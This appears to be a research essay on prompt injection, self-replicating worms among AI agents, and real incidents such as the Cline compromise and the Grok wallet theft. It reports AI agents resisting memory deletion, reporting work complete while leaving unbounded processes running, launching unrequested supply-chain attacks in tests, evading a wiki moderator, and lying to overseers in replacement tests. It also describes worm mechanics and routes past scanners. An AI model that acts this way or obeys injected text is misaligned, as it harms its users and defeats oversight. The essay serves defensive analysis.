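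Setting such limits for each task is tedious, and users who have to do it will tend to grant too much. A fixed program avoids some of this work because it amounts to a list of permissions that covers one task and then expires. A program that only reads reviews can't buy anything, even if the user's account can. AgentVisor tries to do something similar by having a model judge which tools a task requires. This is more flexible, but the model can set the wrong limit.

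### Whether companies use these designs

The available evidence of adoption is mostly about weaker protections used in layers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft hardens its agents' instructions, marks untrusted text so the model can tell it apart, and runs a detector for injections. Nasr and colleagues tested this marking technique, called spotlighting, as one of 12 defences, and their attackers got past it more than 95% of the time. They also got past Model Armor, a detector from Google, in over 90% of cases. Such layers still stop careless attackers, and an attacker has to get through all of them at once, but Nasr and colleagues found that combining several detectors didn't stop their attacks.

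Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which is closer to CaMeL. It labels information by how secret and how trustworthy it is, and ordinary software uses the labels to decide what an agent may do with that information. The fact that a large company has built such a system suggests the approach is practical for at least some products. But PYMNTS doesn't report how many of Microsoft's agents use FIDES, and Microsoft may not have made it the default.

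Piet and colleagues say the standard design for web agents is still to choose each action after reading the page. This works on existing websites without anyone's cooperation, while compile-and-execute needs the site's owner or the agent's developer to build and maintain an interface. A company that sells agents has a reason to prefer the design that works everywhere today, especially when better training keeps lowering the hijacking rates it reports.

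## Whether one injection can spread to many agents

A hijacked agent can only damage what it can reach, so a catastrophe would probably require a great many of them. An attacker could put an injection where many agents will read it, such as on a popular web page. An attacker could also use a self-replicating prompt, which is text that makes an agent pass the same text on to other agents, much as a computer worm copies itself from machine to machine.

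An injection on a web page hijacks some fraction of the agents that read it, and the hijackings stop once somebody takes the page down. A self-replicating prompt can hijack one agent and spread from it to others. Deleting the original then does little good, because each hijacked agent can hold its own copy.

The two can also mix. Deng, Gui and Zhang point out in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) that a hostile page can affect agents that never open it, if they rely on summaries or data from an agent that did. This carries the attack a step or two beyond the page's readers, but it keeps spreading only if each summary still contains text that hijacks the agent that reads it.

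### When an outbreak grows

Whether a self-replicating prompt takes off depends on how many others each hijacked agent hijacks on average. Call this number R. Then

R = c × p × q,

where c is the number of agents that read a hijacked agent's output, p is the chance that the text hijacks a reader, and q is the chance that a hijacked agent passes it on.

Suppose each agent's messages reach 20 others and a hijacked agent passes the text on 40% of the time. If the text hijacks one reader in ten, R is 20 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.8. The first agent hijacks 0.8 others on average, those hijack 0.64, and the numbers keep shrinking. The whole outbreak, including the first agent, averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 agents. If the text hijacks one reader in five instead, R is 1.6 and each generation is larger than the last on average. The tenth generation after the first agent has 1.6^10, or about 110, newly hijacked agents,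 bringing the total to about 290.

Individual outbreaks can vary widely around these averages. If a hijacked agent sends the text either to all 20 readers or to none, the first agent sends it to nobody 60% of the time. About 73% of outbreaks with R = 1.6 die out, while those that reach the tenth generation average around 400 new victims in that generation. The high chance of dying out gives little protection if the attacker can start another outbreak by sending one more message.

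The formula treats every reader as new. In a company where 50 agents all read the same channel, the second hijacked agent mostly reaches agents that have already seen the text, so growth soon slows. The formula also counts only one exposure per reader. An agent that sees the text twice has two chances of falling for it, and if those chances are independent, p rises from 0.1 to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. That raises R from 0.8 to 1.52, so an outbreak that would have died out grows instead.

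The values of p and q can also change from one generation to the next. Agents often summarise or reword what they pass on, which may remove the words that make the injection effective. People also step in by resetting agents or filtering the text, and how much they can do depends on how fast the injection spreads, which R doesn't measure. Ten generations take less than two hours if each takes ten minutes, but more than a week if agents exchange one message a day.

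R is useful to a defender because an outbreak tends to die out once R falls below 1. A modest cut in R can therefore end the spread of a self-replicating prompt, whereas halving a patient attacker's success rate only delays the first hijacking. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.4, letting each agent's output reach 12 others instead of 20 lowers R to 0.96, without any improvement in the model. There is no such threshold when a large number of agents all read the same page.

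### Why shared models make failures coincide

Agents running on the same model have identical parameters, so any weakness that training left in one is in all of them. Twenty office workers who receive the same fraudulent letter, by contrast, differ in experience and suspicion, so one of them may well raise the alarm. The agents won't behave identically, because the software usually chooses each token partly at random, and because their instructions, tools and earlier messages differ. But a text with a good chance of fooling one agent is likely to have a good chance of fooling the others.

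An average p can therefore mislead. Suppose a text hijacks 20% of the agents on one model and none of those on another, and that half of all agents run on each. The average p is 0.1. If each agent's 20 readers are split evenly between the two models, ten are vulnerable, so R is 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. But if the agents on the vulnerable model mostly read one another, as they might in a company that buys all its agents from one supplier, R among them is 1.6.

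R also depends on which attack success rate is used for p. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in the 2026 Gray Swan competition. At that rate, an outbreak would need more than 200 readers per agent to grow, even if every hijacked agent passed the text on. But a self-replicating prompt that is spreading has already worked on at least one agent, so the success rate for reused attacks is a better guide. That rate was at least 50% on the Claude and GPT models. If p is 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, R is 4. This is probably too high, because the text has to work on agents with different set-ups and get each one to pass it on as well as obey it.

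Shared models also make defence easier. A developer that learns of a spreading text can filter it out or train the model against it, and every agent on that model benefits. If agents ran on dozens of different models, each outbreak would probably be smaller, but no single company could stop it.

### Demonstrations from 2024

By 2024, researchers had shown that an attack could spread itself from one AI system to the next. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm. Morris II spread between email assistants by getting them to include the hostile text in messages they sent. In Prompt Infection, Lee and Tiwari passed injections directly between connected language model agents. In Agent Smith, Gu and colleagues used a single image to jailbreak large groups of agents that could process images.

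All three were experiments on test systems. Developers have since replaced the models of that period, so the success rates are weak evidence about today's agents. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *AgentWorm* that Morris II ran on simplified assistants and never gained lasting control of them. It stopped once the assistant no longer retrieved the poisoned email. They have an interest in stressing what their own attack adds, but the limitation is real and matters when judging the risk of a large outbreak.

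### A worm on unmodified agent software

Zhang and colleagues attacked OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and connect to messaging services. The project reported more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026. Each copy keeps text files describing its character and working rules, which it loads at the start of every session and can edit.

The attack gets an agent to add the attacker's instructions to its own rules. The agent then follows them whenever it restarts, and one of them is to pass the text on to others in its shared chats. The researchers tried three ways of delivering the text: a link to a web page, an add-on package from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and a message containing the instructions. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the text, carried out a harmful instruction after a restart, and then included the text in its reply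 to an ordinary request in a new channel.

Across five models, 63% of 2,250 trials succeeded. A trial succeeded only if the model both fell for the text and passed it on, so the success rate is a rough estimate of p × q. At that rate, an outbreak would grow if the text reached more than about 1.6 readers (1 ÷ 0.63) per compromised agent.

| Model | Success rate | Readers per agent needed for R = 1 |
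|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 84% | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 1.3 |
| GLM-5 | 56% | 1.8 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 56% | 1.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 2.5 |

These rates are far above those in the public competitions, and the set-up explains part of the difference. The hijacked agent could talk to its target for up to eight turns and start again up to twice if it failed. On DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate was 54% after one attempt and 78% after three. Also, none of the five models is from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

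The attack's success depended as much on how it reached the agent as on the model. Attacks through marketplace packages succeeded 82% of the time overall and at least 87% of the time on four of the five models, compared with 51% for web links and 55% for direct messages. GLM-5 resisted most direct messages but accepted 90% of the packages. Agents on different models can therefore fail together if their shared platform encourages them to trust the same source.

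In a further test, the researchers let chains run for up to five hops. The average chain reached 4.8 hops with packages, 4.1 with web links and 3.0 with direct messages. Agents have to rewrite a direct message to pass it on, and each time the instructions became vaguer and sounded less official. Links and packages don't degrade because every new victim fetches the same file. But they depend on that file staying available, which makes packages the easiest to cut off. If the marketplace removes a package, agents that already have the instructions keep them, but other agents can no longer fetch it on their recommendation.

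Zhang and colleagues also estimate how far such a worm could spread. They assume that each agent meets five others per round of interaction, which gives an R of 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. In their model of 40,000 agents, more than 90% end up infected if operators clean 5% of infected agents per round, and between 37% and 58% if they clean half. If each agent meets only one other per round and operators clean half the infected agents, the modelled outbreak dies out. These estimates are calculated, and the experiments themselves ran on a few copies of OpenClaw on one computer, linked by a simulated messaging channel.

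The researchers expect a real outbreak to be slower, because real channels are full of other messages, some platforms would cut or block the text, and a person might notice an agent asking others to change their settings. When they tried the attack on another program, Hermes Agent, the program's security scanner blocked the original versions every time. A rewritten version got past the scanner and succeeded in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for packages on OpenClaw with the same model. A human did the rewriting, and a worm in the wild would not have that help.

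### What stopped it

Written warnings in the agents' own rules helped only a little. The most specific warnings, which told agents never to change their files at a stranger's request, cut the success rate from 65% to 37% on the four models tested. If each agent contacted five others, R would still be about 1.9.

Blocking the agents from running commands kept them from carrying out the harmful instructions, but they still saved the text and passed it on about as often as before, so an agent would have looked healthy to its operator while it infected others. OpenClaw's sandbox, which confines the agent's tools to a temporary environment, brought the attack's success rate to zero, because changes to the rules vanished at the end of the session and never reached the real file.

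Among 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub, Zhang and colleagues found none with the sandbox turned on. Published files are not a representative sample, and many of these were templates rather than running agents. The finding still fits the familiar pattern that people seldom turn on protections that are off by default.

The sandbox result may also overstate the protection, because the test measured transmission only after a restart. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, found that agents on one platform could still forward hostile text when they had no permission to write files, although the infection didn't last. When the agents instead lost the ability to send messages, the infection lasted but couldn't spread.

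Zha and Wang tested three open-source agent platforms, whose names they withheld while the maintainers worked on fixes. They used their own accounts on real messaging services and involved no outside users. On each platform, one message infected a chain of three agents with no further human action, because the agents woke on a schedule, reread their saved tasks and sent messages. A fourth chain crossed from one platform to another without adaptation. That is a stronger claim than Zhang and colleagues could make for Hermes Agent, but the evidence is weaker. Zha and Wang report success rates of 100% on two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but don't say how many trials they ran. Both are small models, far from the best available in 2026.

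Their proposed defence tracks which files contain text from untrusted sources. Software outside the model then prevents an agent from rereading such a file while the agent can send messages or change settings, and removes those abilities from an agent that has just read something from outside. They prove that no worm can persist and spread under these rules if the software detects every time an agent reads untrusted text and treats everything the agent writes afterwards as untrusted. Like other rules of this kind, these make agents less useful, because software that can't tell whether forwarding a colleague's message is harmless has to block it or ask somebody.

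### Injection inside a team of agents

Most agents that read one another's output today probably do so within a single product, where one agent assigns work to the others. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Paul and Nandy (2026) built a test system of this kind with six agents that analyse financial filings. One coordinates, and the others retrieve documents, run calculations, analyse results, check regulatory compliance and produce the output. Paul and Nandy tried 14 types of attack with 50 texts each, and counted an attack as successful when an agent did something outside its role.

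Hostile text in documents and other tool results succeeded 43% of the time. Hostile text in messages from an agent the attacker already controlled succeeded against other agents 31% of the time. Attacks that went through the coordinator, for example by making it send sensitive work to an agent with no compliance checks, succeeded 28% of the time. Paul and Nandy call these coordinator attacks cascades and consider them the most damaging, because one compromised agent then spoils the whole system's result.

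The 31% is close in meaning to p, but the experiment has no counterpart to q, because it counted an agent as compromised as soon as it overstepped its role, whether or not it passed the instructions on. The tests also used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all released in 2024, and Paul and Nandy report the highest rate among the three for each attack. Current models would probably do better. Six agents are also too few for an epidemic, so the danger here is a corrupted report or payment.

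Adding a digital signature and a record of origin to every message reduced successful attacks between agents from 31% to 2.8%. It isn't obvious why, because a signature shows which agent sent a message, and a hijacked agent using its normal channel would presumably sign its messages as usual. The benefit of restricting each agent to the tools for its role is easier to understand, since the restriction works even if the agent is fully hijacked. With all four of their defences in place, Paul and Nandy give an overall attack success rate of 4.2%, although the rates they list for each category average 3.2%.

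Evidence of this sort is still scarce. In *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies and found that most of the experiments attacked single agents. Fewer tested complex groups of agents or long-running attacks. They caution that this describes the studies they selected, not the whole field.

### The Cline compromise

The case people most often cite as real-world spread began with Cline, an open-source AI programming tool with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up an agent to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. The agent ran on Claude, could execute commands, and read reports that anyone with a GitHub account could file.

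In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (writing as adnanthekhan) found that an injection in a report's title could make the agent run an attacker's code. The agent had few permissions, but it shared a store of temporary files with the system that built Cline's nightly releases. The attacker could fill that store with junk until GitHub discarded the genuine files, then replace them with altered ones. When the nightly build used the altered files, it would run the attacker's code and expose the credentials for publishing Cline. Khan tried the injection on a copy of the project, and it worked every time. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.5, the model that contestants found hardest to hijack in the 2026 competition.

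Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and got no useful answer until he made it public on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within half an hour and began replacing its credentials. According to the company's account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), somebody deleted the wrong credential for npm, the service that distributes Cline's command-line version, and left the exposed one working.

On 17 February an unknown person used it to publish an altered version of Cline, which stayed up for about eight hours. The program itself was unchanged, but the installer also installed OpenClaw. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) puts the number of downloads at about 4,000, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

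News of this kind easily becomes "an injection infected 4,000 machines", which runs several different steps together.

| Step | How it happened | How far it reached |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacking the agent that sorted reports | Prompt injection, if the intruder used the route Khan had found | One agent |
| Stealing the publishing credential | Altered files in a shared build store, a conventional technique | Cline's release system |
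| Distributing the altered version | Ordinary software distribution through npm | About 4,000 downloads |
| Installing OpenClaw | A command in the altered installer | An unknown number of machines |

The number of downloads may exceed the number of machines, since automated systems may fetch the same package repeatedly. It is also uncertain whether the intruder used injection. Khan saw signs of tampering in Cline's nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February, before he published, and on 10 February an anonymous person wrote to him claiming to have working credentials. He calls the sorting agent the most obvious way in but says it is unclear whether the intruder used it. The newsletter *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* states as fact that the intruder did. Rizwan attributes the incident to the flaw but gives no evidence of the particular injection.

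At most, the injection hijacked one agent, and that agent never passed the text to another. People and build systems got OpenClaw by installing an update from a source they trusted. Criminals abused software distribution long before language models existed, and doing so doesn't require hijacking an agent. Likhith considers the unwanted program a dangerous foothold because it can run commands and read passwords. Rizwan replies that OpenClaw is a legitimate program and that the intruder delivered no malicious code. However, the intruder could have installed something worse.

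The Cline case is therefore little help in estimating R, but it shows how much one hijacking can matter when the agent is connected to a software release system. A self-replicating prompt has to succeed again with each new agent, whereas an agent connected to a release system has to be hijacked only once, because ordinary updates then spread the attacker's code. Those updates run code directly, so it makes no difference whether the recipient's model resists injection. Maintainers can withdraw a bad update in hours, as Cline did, but many people may have installed it by then.

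### Whether agents have infected one another outside a laboratory

No experiment or incident described here documents a self-replicating prompt spreading between agents in ordinary use. The worms on OpenClaw and the three unnamed platforms spread only among the researchers' own agents. In the Hugging Face incident, agents recruited one another by message and did real damage to an outside company, but they were all running OpenAI's tests and no outsider had written the messages.

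Narayanan and Kapoor also knew of no such worm in 2024, when few people had agents that could send messages on their own. By 2026 many more did, so the continued absence of a known outbreak means somewhat more than it did then. Perhaps few agents read messages from other people's agents yet, which would keep c low whatever the models' weaknesses. An outbreak could also escape notice, because agents reword the text as they pass it on, so a search for one exact phrase would miss most copies. A large outbreak that stole money or deleted files would be hard to overlook, but a small one with no visible effects might go undetected.

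## How much harm a hijacked agent would do, and who would direct it

Nobody has reported a self-replicating prompt spreading among ordinary agents, but people have been planting simpler injections on public websites for some time. These injections are the best available record of what attackers want agents to do. Most contain only minor requests, and the confirmed harm is even smaller.

### What injections on the web ask for

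In April 2026 Google published the results of a search for injections in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web in which each monthly snapshot holds 2 to 3 billion pages. The researchers searched for familiar phrases such as "if you are an AI", used Gemini to classify whether each passage was out of place in its document, and checked the remaining cases by hand. They needed the last two steps because most pages containing such phrases are articles about prompt injection.

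Most of the genuine injections were mild. Some site owners asked AI systems to change their tone as a joke, to add context to a summary or to recommend one business over its rivals. Others wanted to keep AI systems out, and one tried to lure them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number asked for private data, and several told the agent to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work and that most of the people who wrote them were experimenting or playing pranks. It did not see significant numbers of attacks using the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

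Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google doesn't give the underlying counts, so the increase could be a few pages or many.

In the same week, Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* described ten injections that the security company Forcepoint had found on live sites. One gave the agent a PayPal link and step-by-step instructions for sending $5,000. Others asked for a secret key, steered donations to a payment link, or contained a command to delete what looks like a backup directory. Sewani considers the PayPal text ready for use in an attack, and takes wording shared between sites as a sign of organised tooling.

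Some of the ten don't look like attempts to do harm. One told the AI to write a poem about corn, and another told it to keep inserting the word "cows". The text that asked for the secret key also told the AI not to reveal "the flag", a common name for the hidden string in a hacking exercise, so it may have been part of a puzzle. Forcepoint doesn't say how many pages it searched or name any victim. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares the two studies and notes that neither found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

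In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of how common injections are. They analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. Most came from a few templates, and about 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. In 5,200 controlled tests on 13 models, smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when given a page as plain text, and less often when also given its structure.

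Google and Forcepoint searched for known phrases, which a skilled attacker would avoid. An attacker targeting one company's agent would also have little reason to publish the injection on the open web when they could email it. These studies therefore give a fair picture of casual attackers but could easily miss a careful one.

### Harm attempted and harm confirmed

Some later finds are more clearly criminal. In July 2026 Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two malicious sites, one of which claimed to offer Python software. Human visitors saw a demand to pay for a key, and agents also received hidden instructions for paying a "license fee" of 0.0012 ether, a few dollars' worth of cryptocurrency, to the attacker's wallet.

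SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* reports that Zscaler tested the page on an agent with payment tools, using 26 models. Four paid: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested, so there is no evidence that a real agent fell for it. A Zscaler researcher suspects that the attacker asked for only a few dollars to stay within agents' spending limits. If so, the limits reduced how much the attacker tried to steal with each payment.

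A larger theft succeeded in May 2026. A cryptocurrency wallet was linked to Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, and accepted commands only from Grok's account on X. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the attacker gave the wallet a digital collectible that unlocked its transfer tools, then used a coded message to get Grok to authorise a transfer. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) adds that the message was in Morse code and values the stolen tokens at $150,000 to $200,000. The company behind the wallet said about 80% of the funds had come back and the rest was in dispute.

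Security researchers have shown that an attacker could go beyond stealing from a wallet and run commands with all of a developer's privileges. *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes an attack through Sentry, a service that collects reports of software errors. Anyone can send Sentry a false report using an identifier that websites publish openly. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent reads the false report and runs the command in it. The company Tenet Security confirmed the weakness against more than 100 real targets, reported an 85% success rate on popular coding agents and counted at least 2,388 exposed organisations.

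| Case in 2026 | What the attacker's text sought | Harm confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's search of the web | Mostly jokes and promotion; a few attempts to steal data or delete files | None reported |
| Forcepoint's ten injections | Among other things, $5,000, a secret key and the deletion of files | None reported |
| Zscaler's payment page | A few dollars from each agent | Four of 26 models paid in a test; no matching payment in the wallet |
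| Grok-linked wallet | Cryptocurrency worth $150,000 or more | Stolen, with about 80% returned |
| Tenet's false error reports | Control of developers' computers | Worked in the company's tests; no criminal use reported |

None of this comes near a catastrophe. Google suggests that attackers used to find injection exotic and difficult, and that the systems they compromised often couldn't carry out harmful actions reliably. It expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication as agents become more capable and criminals automate their work. The small losses so far are therefore better evidence about the agents of 2025 than about those that companies are now releasing.

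### What a redirected agent could do

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The company's 2025 framework reserves that level for models that could, for example, devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a high-level goal. A single injected sentence can state such a goal, but that doesn't by itself show that whoever hijacks the model gets an expert hacker.

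The UK AI Security Institute tested a version of GPT-6 Astra in simulation before its release. The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026) that the model completed a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder tampers with software that others will install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the scope of the exercise.

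These results do not show that an injection could make an agent use the same ability. The institute ran its test with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, and OpenAI says the version it sells refuses advanced cyber requests. An agent that answers a shop's email may also lack the tools and computing power for a long attack. Above all, a model in a test gets its task from someone entitled to set it. For an injection to work, the agent has to abandon its user's task and stick with the new one for perhaps hundreds of steps, and skill at hacking doesn't imply that it will.

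But it is concerning that nobody requested the attacks, because this suggests that a model may break into systems whenever doing so helps with its task. If so, an attacker would not have to mention hacking. The injected text could set an innocent-sounding task that is very hard to finish by permitted means. OpenAI's agents were accidentally in roughly that position when they attacked Hugging Face, though they ran without the usual filters. None of the studies discussed here tested this directly by planting such a task in a web page and leaving the filters on.

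### Two weeks of attacks on live agents

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), provides the most realistic evidence on what outsiders can get an agent to do. In February 2026 the team set up six agents using OpenClaw, the open-source software that the worm researchers attacked. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an email account, memory files and its own virtual machine, with unrestricted use of the command line. Its owner talked to it through the chat service Discord. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

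Researchers found at least ten significant security breaches. One of them, a stranger to an agent named Ash, complained of an earlier mistake and said time was running out, and Ash gave him a list of 124 emails and the full text of nine. Another researcher got the agents to keep an ever-growing record of their conversations with her, then sent ten large attachments and brought down the mail server. A third persuaded two agents to answer each other's messages, which they did for about an hour.

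The researchers wanted to show that such failures were possible, so they did not estimate how often the failures would occur. They also ignored OpenClaw's security advice, which warns against letting strangers talk to an agent directly. Many of the attacks, unlike text hidden in a web page, were open requests from somebody the agent knew was not its owner. The study still gives some evidence on each of three things that could prevent a hijacker from causing a catastrophe with an agent: the agent may refuse, forget the injected aim, or drop the aim when somebody corrects it.

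### Whether the agent would refuse

Hijacked agents keep their safety training, and in several cases it led them to refuse. One researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system update containing encoded instructions for other agents to send out their identifiers and spread a false alarm. The agent decoded the text, recognised an attempt to steal data and refused. It also refused when the same instructions arrived in a picture. Another agent refused to forge an email's sender address, however harmless the researcher made the exercise sound.

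But their refusals depended more on how bad a request looked than on what it would do. An agent called Jarvis refused to tell someone the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails. When the same person asked for the whole email, Jarvis provided it, including the Social Security number, bank account and medical details.

In the most elaborate attack, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to it in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document and later added "holidays" on which agents should behave in certain ways. On one holiday, Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash refused about half the time. The researcher reworded the instructions after each refusal, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case.

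None of these tasks was gravely harmful. An agent might resist a request to help kill people for much longer, since developers work hardest on refusals of that kind. A hijacker, like a jailbreaker, could try to get around these refusals by splitting the task into parts that each look harmless.

A hijacker could also avoid the refusal by keeping the agent ignorant of the harm. For example, an agent that helps run a power grid might read a forged report that a line is under repair and switch the line off without suspecting an attack, because that would be the right response if the report were true. Safety training offers little protection here, so the grid depends on the engineers and on checks by other software.

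This trick works best for single actions. A plan to cut off a country's electricity and keep it off would need many steps, adjusted as engineers responded. If the attacker leaves that planning to the agent, the agent has to understand what it is trying to achieve, which gives it many chances to refuse. The attacker could instead hide the aim and plan every step, but then the agent's intelligence would add much less. Refusal is therefore a bigger obstacle to catastrophes that depend on the agent's planning than to a single destructive act.

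### Whether the aim would last

The constitution attack also shows how an outsider's instructions can outlast a session. Ash found the link when it reread its memory in later conversations, and the researcher could change the orders at any time by editing the linked document. When another agent asked about the constitution, Ash shared the link without anyone telling it to. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory, the same kind of weakness, among four attacks that separate teams published within ten days in July.

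But an agent can store an instruction without working towards it. The researcher usually had to ask Ash to read the constitution and act on it that day. OpenClaw lets agents act unprompted, through scheduled tasks and a check every 30 minutes, but the agents in the study rarely used either for projects of their own. They kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to work independently. An agent that needs this much prompting to serve its owner is unlikely to carry on a stranger's campaign by itself.

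Newer agents may show more initiative. The ones that attacked Hugging Face five months later kept a project going for days, so defenders can't rely on agents' lack of initiative as protection.

The effects of an injection can also continue after the agent has stopped working on the task. When a researcher asked Ash to keep watching a file that Ash's own checks would alter, it started two small programs with no stopping condition, reported the job complete and moved on. Resetting Ash's memory would not have stopped the programs.

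### Whether the agent would defend the aim

Takeover would require more than a lasting aim, because people would notice the damage and try to stop the agents. Several research groups have tested how models respond to such attempts by giving them a written goal, then letting them discover that somebody intended to replace them, change the goal or switch them off. Some models sometimes interfered with the people in charge or lied about what they had done. How often they did so depended a good deal on how strongly the instructions stressed the goal.

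In the best-known of these tests, the goal came from the developer's or user's instructions, which the model is supposed to follow, rather than from an injection. These tests show that a model can defend a goal that did not come from training, which supports part of the case for treating hijacking as a separate route. But a model might protect a goal assigned by its operator and still give up one from a web page as soon as the operator objected.

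One episode with Ash points that way. Ash had named several researchers in a public post without asking them, and one of them, who was not its owner, pressed it for larger and larger amends. Ash eventually promised to leave the Discord server and repeated that promise for more than an hour. It changed course after a single message from its owner, who said that the server was Ash's and that Ash could throw out anyone who wanted it gone. Ash answered, "Understood. I'll stay."

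Ash did refuse one of the researcher's demands. It would not delete its entire memory file, saying that this would mean ceasing to exist "as a coherent agent". Something like resistance to being reset can evidently appear in an agent that nobody told to protect itself. Here Ash was resisting an outsider, and another researcher easily got past the resistance by changing his display name to that of Ash's owner and opening a new private channel, where Ash had no record of earlier suspicious requests. Ash then deleted its memory and configuration files and handed over administrative access.

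That last attack suggests that an agent can be dangerous without defending anything. If the attacker convinces the agent that they are its owner, it will still be willing to accept correction, but from the attacker. The real owner can still shut down the machine if they control it and realise what has happened.

Some new evidence also suggests that agents can keep evading a person who is trying to stop them. *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months, evaded its moderator's efforts to remove them and used tactics that echoed those in the Hugging Face breach. But "hijack" in the title refers to what the agents did to the site, and the moderator had no authority over them, so the incident doesn't show whether a hijacked agent would resist its own operator.

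### Who would give the orders

Criminals are the people most likely to direct hijacked agents. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, reports that discussions on closed criminal forums have moved beyond theory and that sellers now refine and advertise tools for indirect injection. Cybersecurity Dive gives a price of $150 a month. The market still seems young. Sophos finds that only a limited number of criminals use generative AI in their work, although since January 2026 more of them have been trying to recruit people who know how to use it.

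Cheap tools would make thefts more frequent without giving thieves a reason to want a catastrophe. Thieves could still cause deaths by accident, for example by locking a hospital's records for ransom. Someone with worse intentions could also rent the same tool for the same $150 that a thief pays.

States have more skill and patience than criminals, and some of their aims are far more destructive. An intelligence service could spend months finding an injection that works on the model a rival uses, then save it for a war. If it could hijack agents already working inside a power company or a logistics network, it wouldn't need to break in. But a state generally wants to choose when an attack begins and to be able to call it off, which is difficult with an agent that responds unpredictably to instructions. A state that only wants to spy would also avoid visible damage, because that would reveal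 its access.

Such attacks could be catastrophic if they shut down electricity or water for long enough, but they would not amount to AI takeover.

A few people want mass death for its own sake. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and plenty of money, but its 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed only a little over a dozen people, largely because the cult failed to make and spread the poison effectively. Hijacking an agent might give a similar group access to an organisation's equipment that it could never get openly. It would not provide the practical skill the cult lacked unless the agent also did the planning, which is the kind of task safety training should make an agent most likely to refuse.

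A misaligned AI could also write the injections, which is consistent with the argument that an AI with its own aims could take over. The remaining possibility is that someone starts an attack and nobody directs it afterwards.

### NotPetya and attacks that escape their authors

The best precedent for an attack that escaped its makers' control is NotPetya, malware released on 27 June 2017. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military. The attackers had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used for their taxes, and sent the malware out through the program's updates. It looked like ransomware, but paying did not recover the files, because the malware was designed to destroy them.

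NotPetya then spread by itself. It used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier, and it collected passwords from the memory of infected machines to get into others that had the patch. Any multinational with an office in Ukraine was exposed. The victims included the shipping company Maersk, the drugmaker Merck and a European subsidiary of FedEx, as well as the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Andy Greenberg's account for Wired, *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), gives a White House estimate of more than $10 billion in total damage.

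It is still unclear whether the attackers misjudged how far the attack would spread or didn't care. It began as an attack on one country's businesses but caused losses worldwide, and nobody was directing it once it was spreading.

Hijacked agents could cause something similar in two ways. One would closely resemble NotPetya. An injection would compromise a single agent connected to a widely used program's release system, as may have happened with Cline, and ordinary malicious code would then spread and do the damage. The institute's tests of Astra are relevant because NotPetya began when attackers tampered with software that others install.

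The other route would use a self-replicating prompt, which is less comparable to NotPetya. NotPetya did the same thing on each machine, whereas an agent interprets the text it receives. The prompt's author could tell agents to disable servers only in one country, and most agents would understand that limit. But the OpenClaw worm's instructions became vaguer as agents reworded them, so the limit might be lost while the instruction to cause damage survived. Agents can also add aims of their own. In *Agents of Chaos*, two agents set up to answer each other's messages ended up designing a protocol for coordinating agents, which nobody had asked for.

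NotPetya also carried its own code for breaking into computers, which most injections lack. A highly capable agent could make up for this by finding software flaws itself, if it had the tools and did not refuse to use them.

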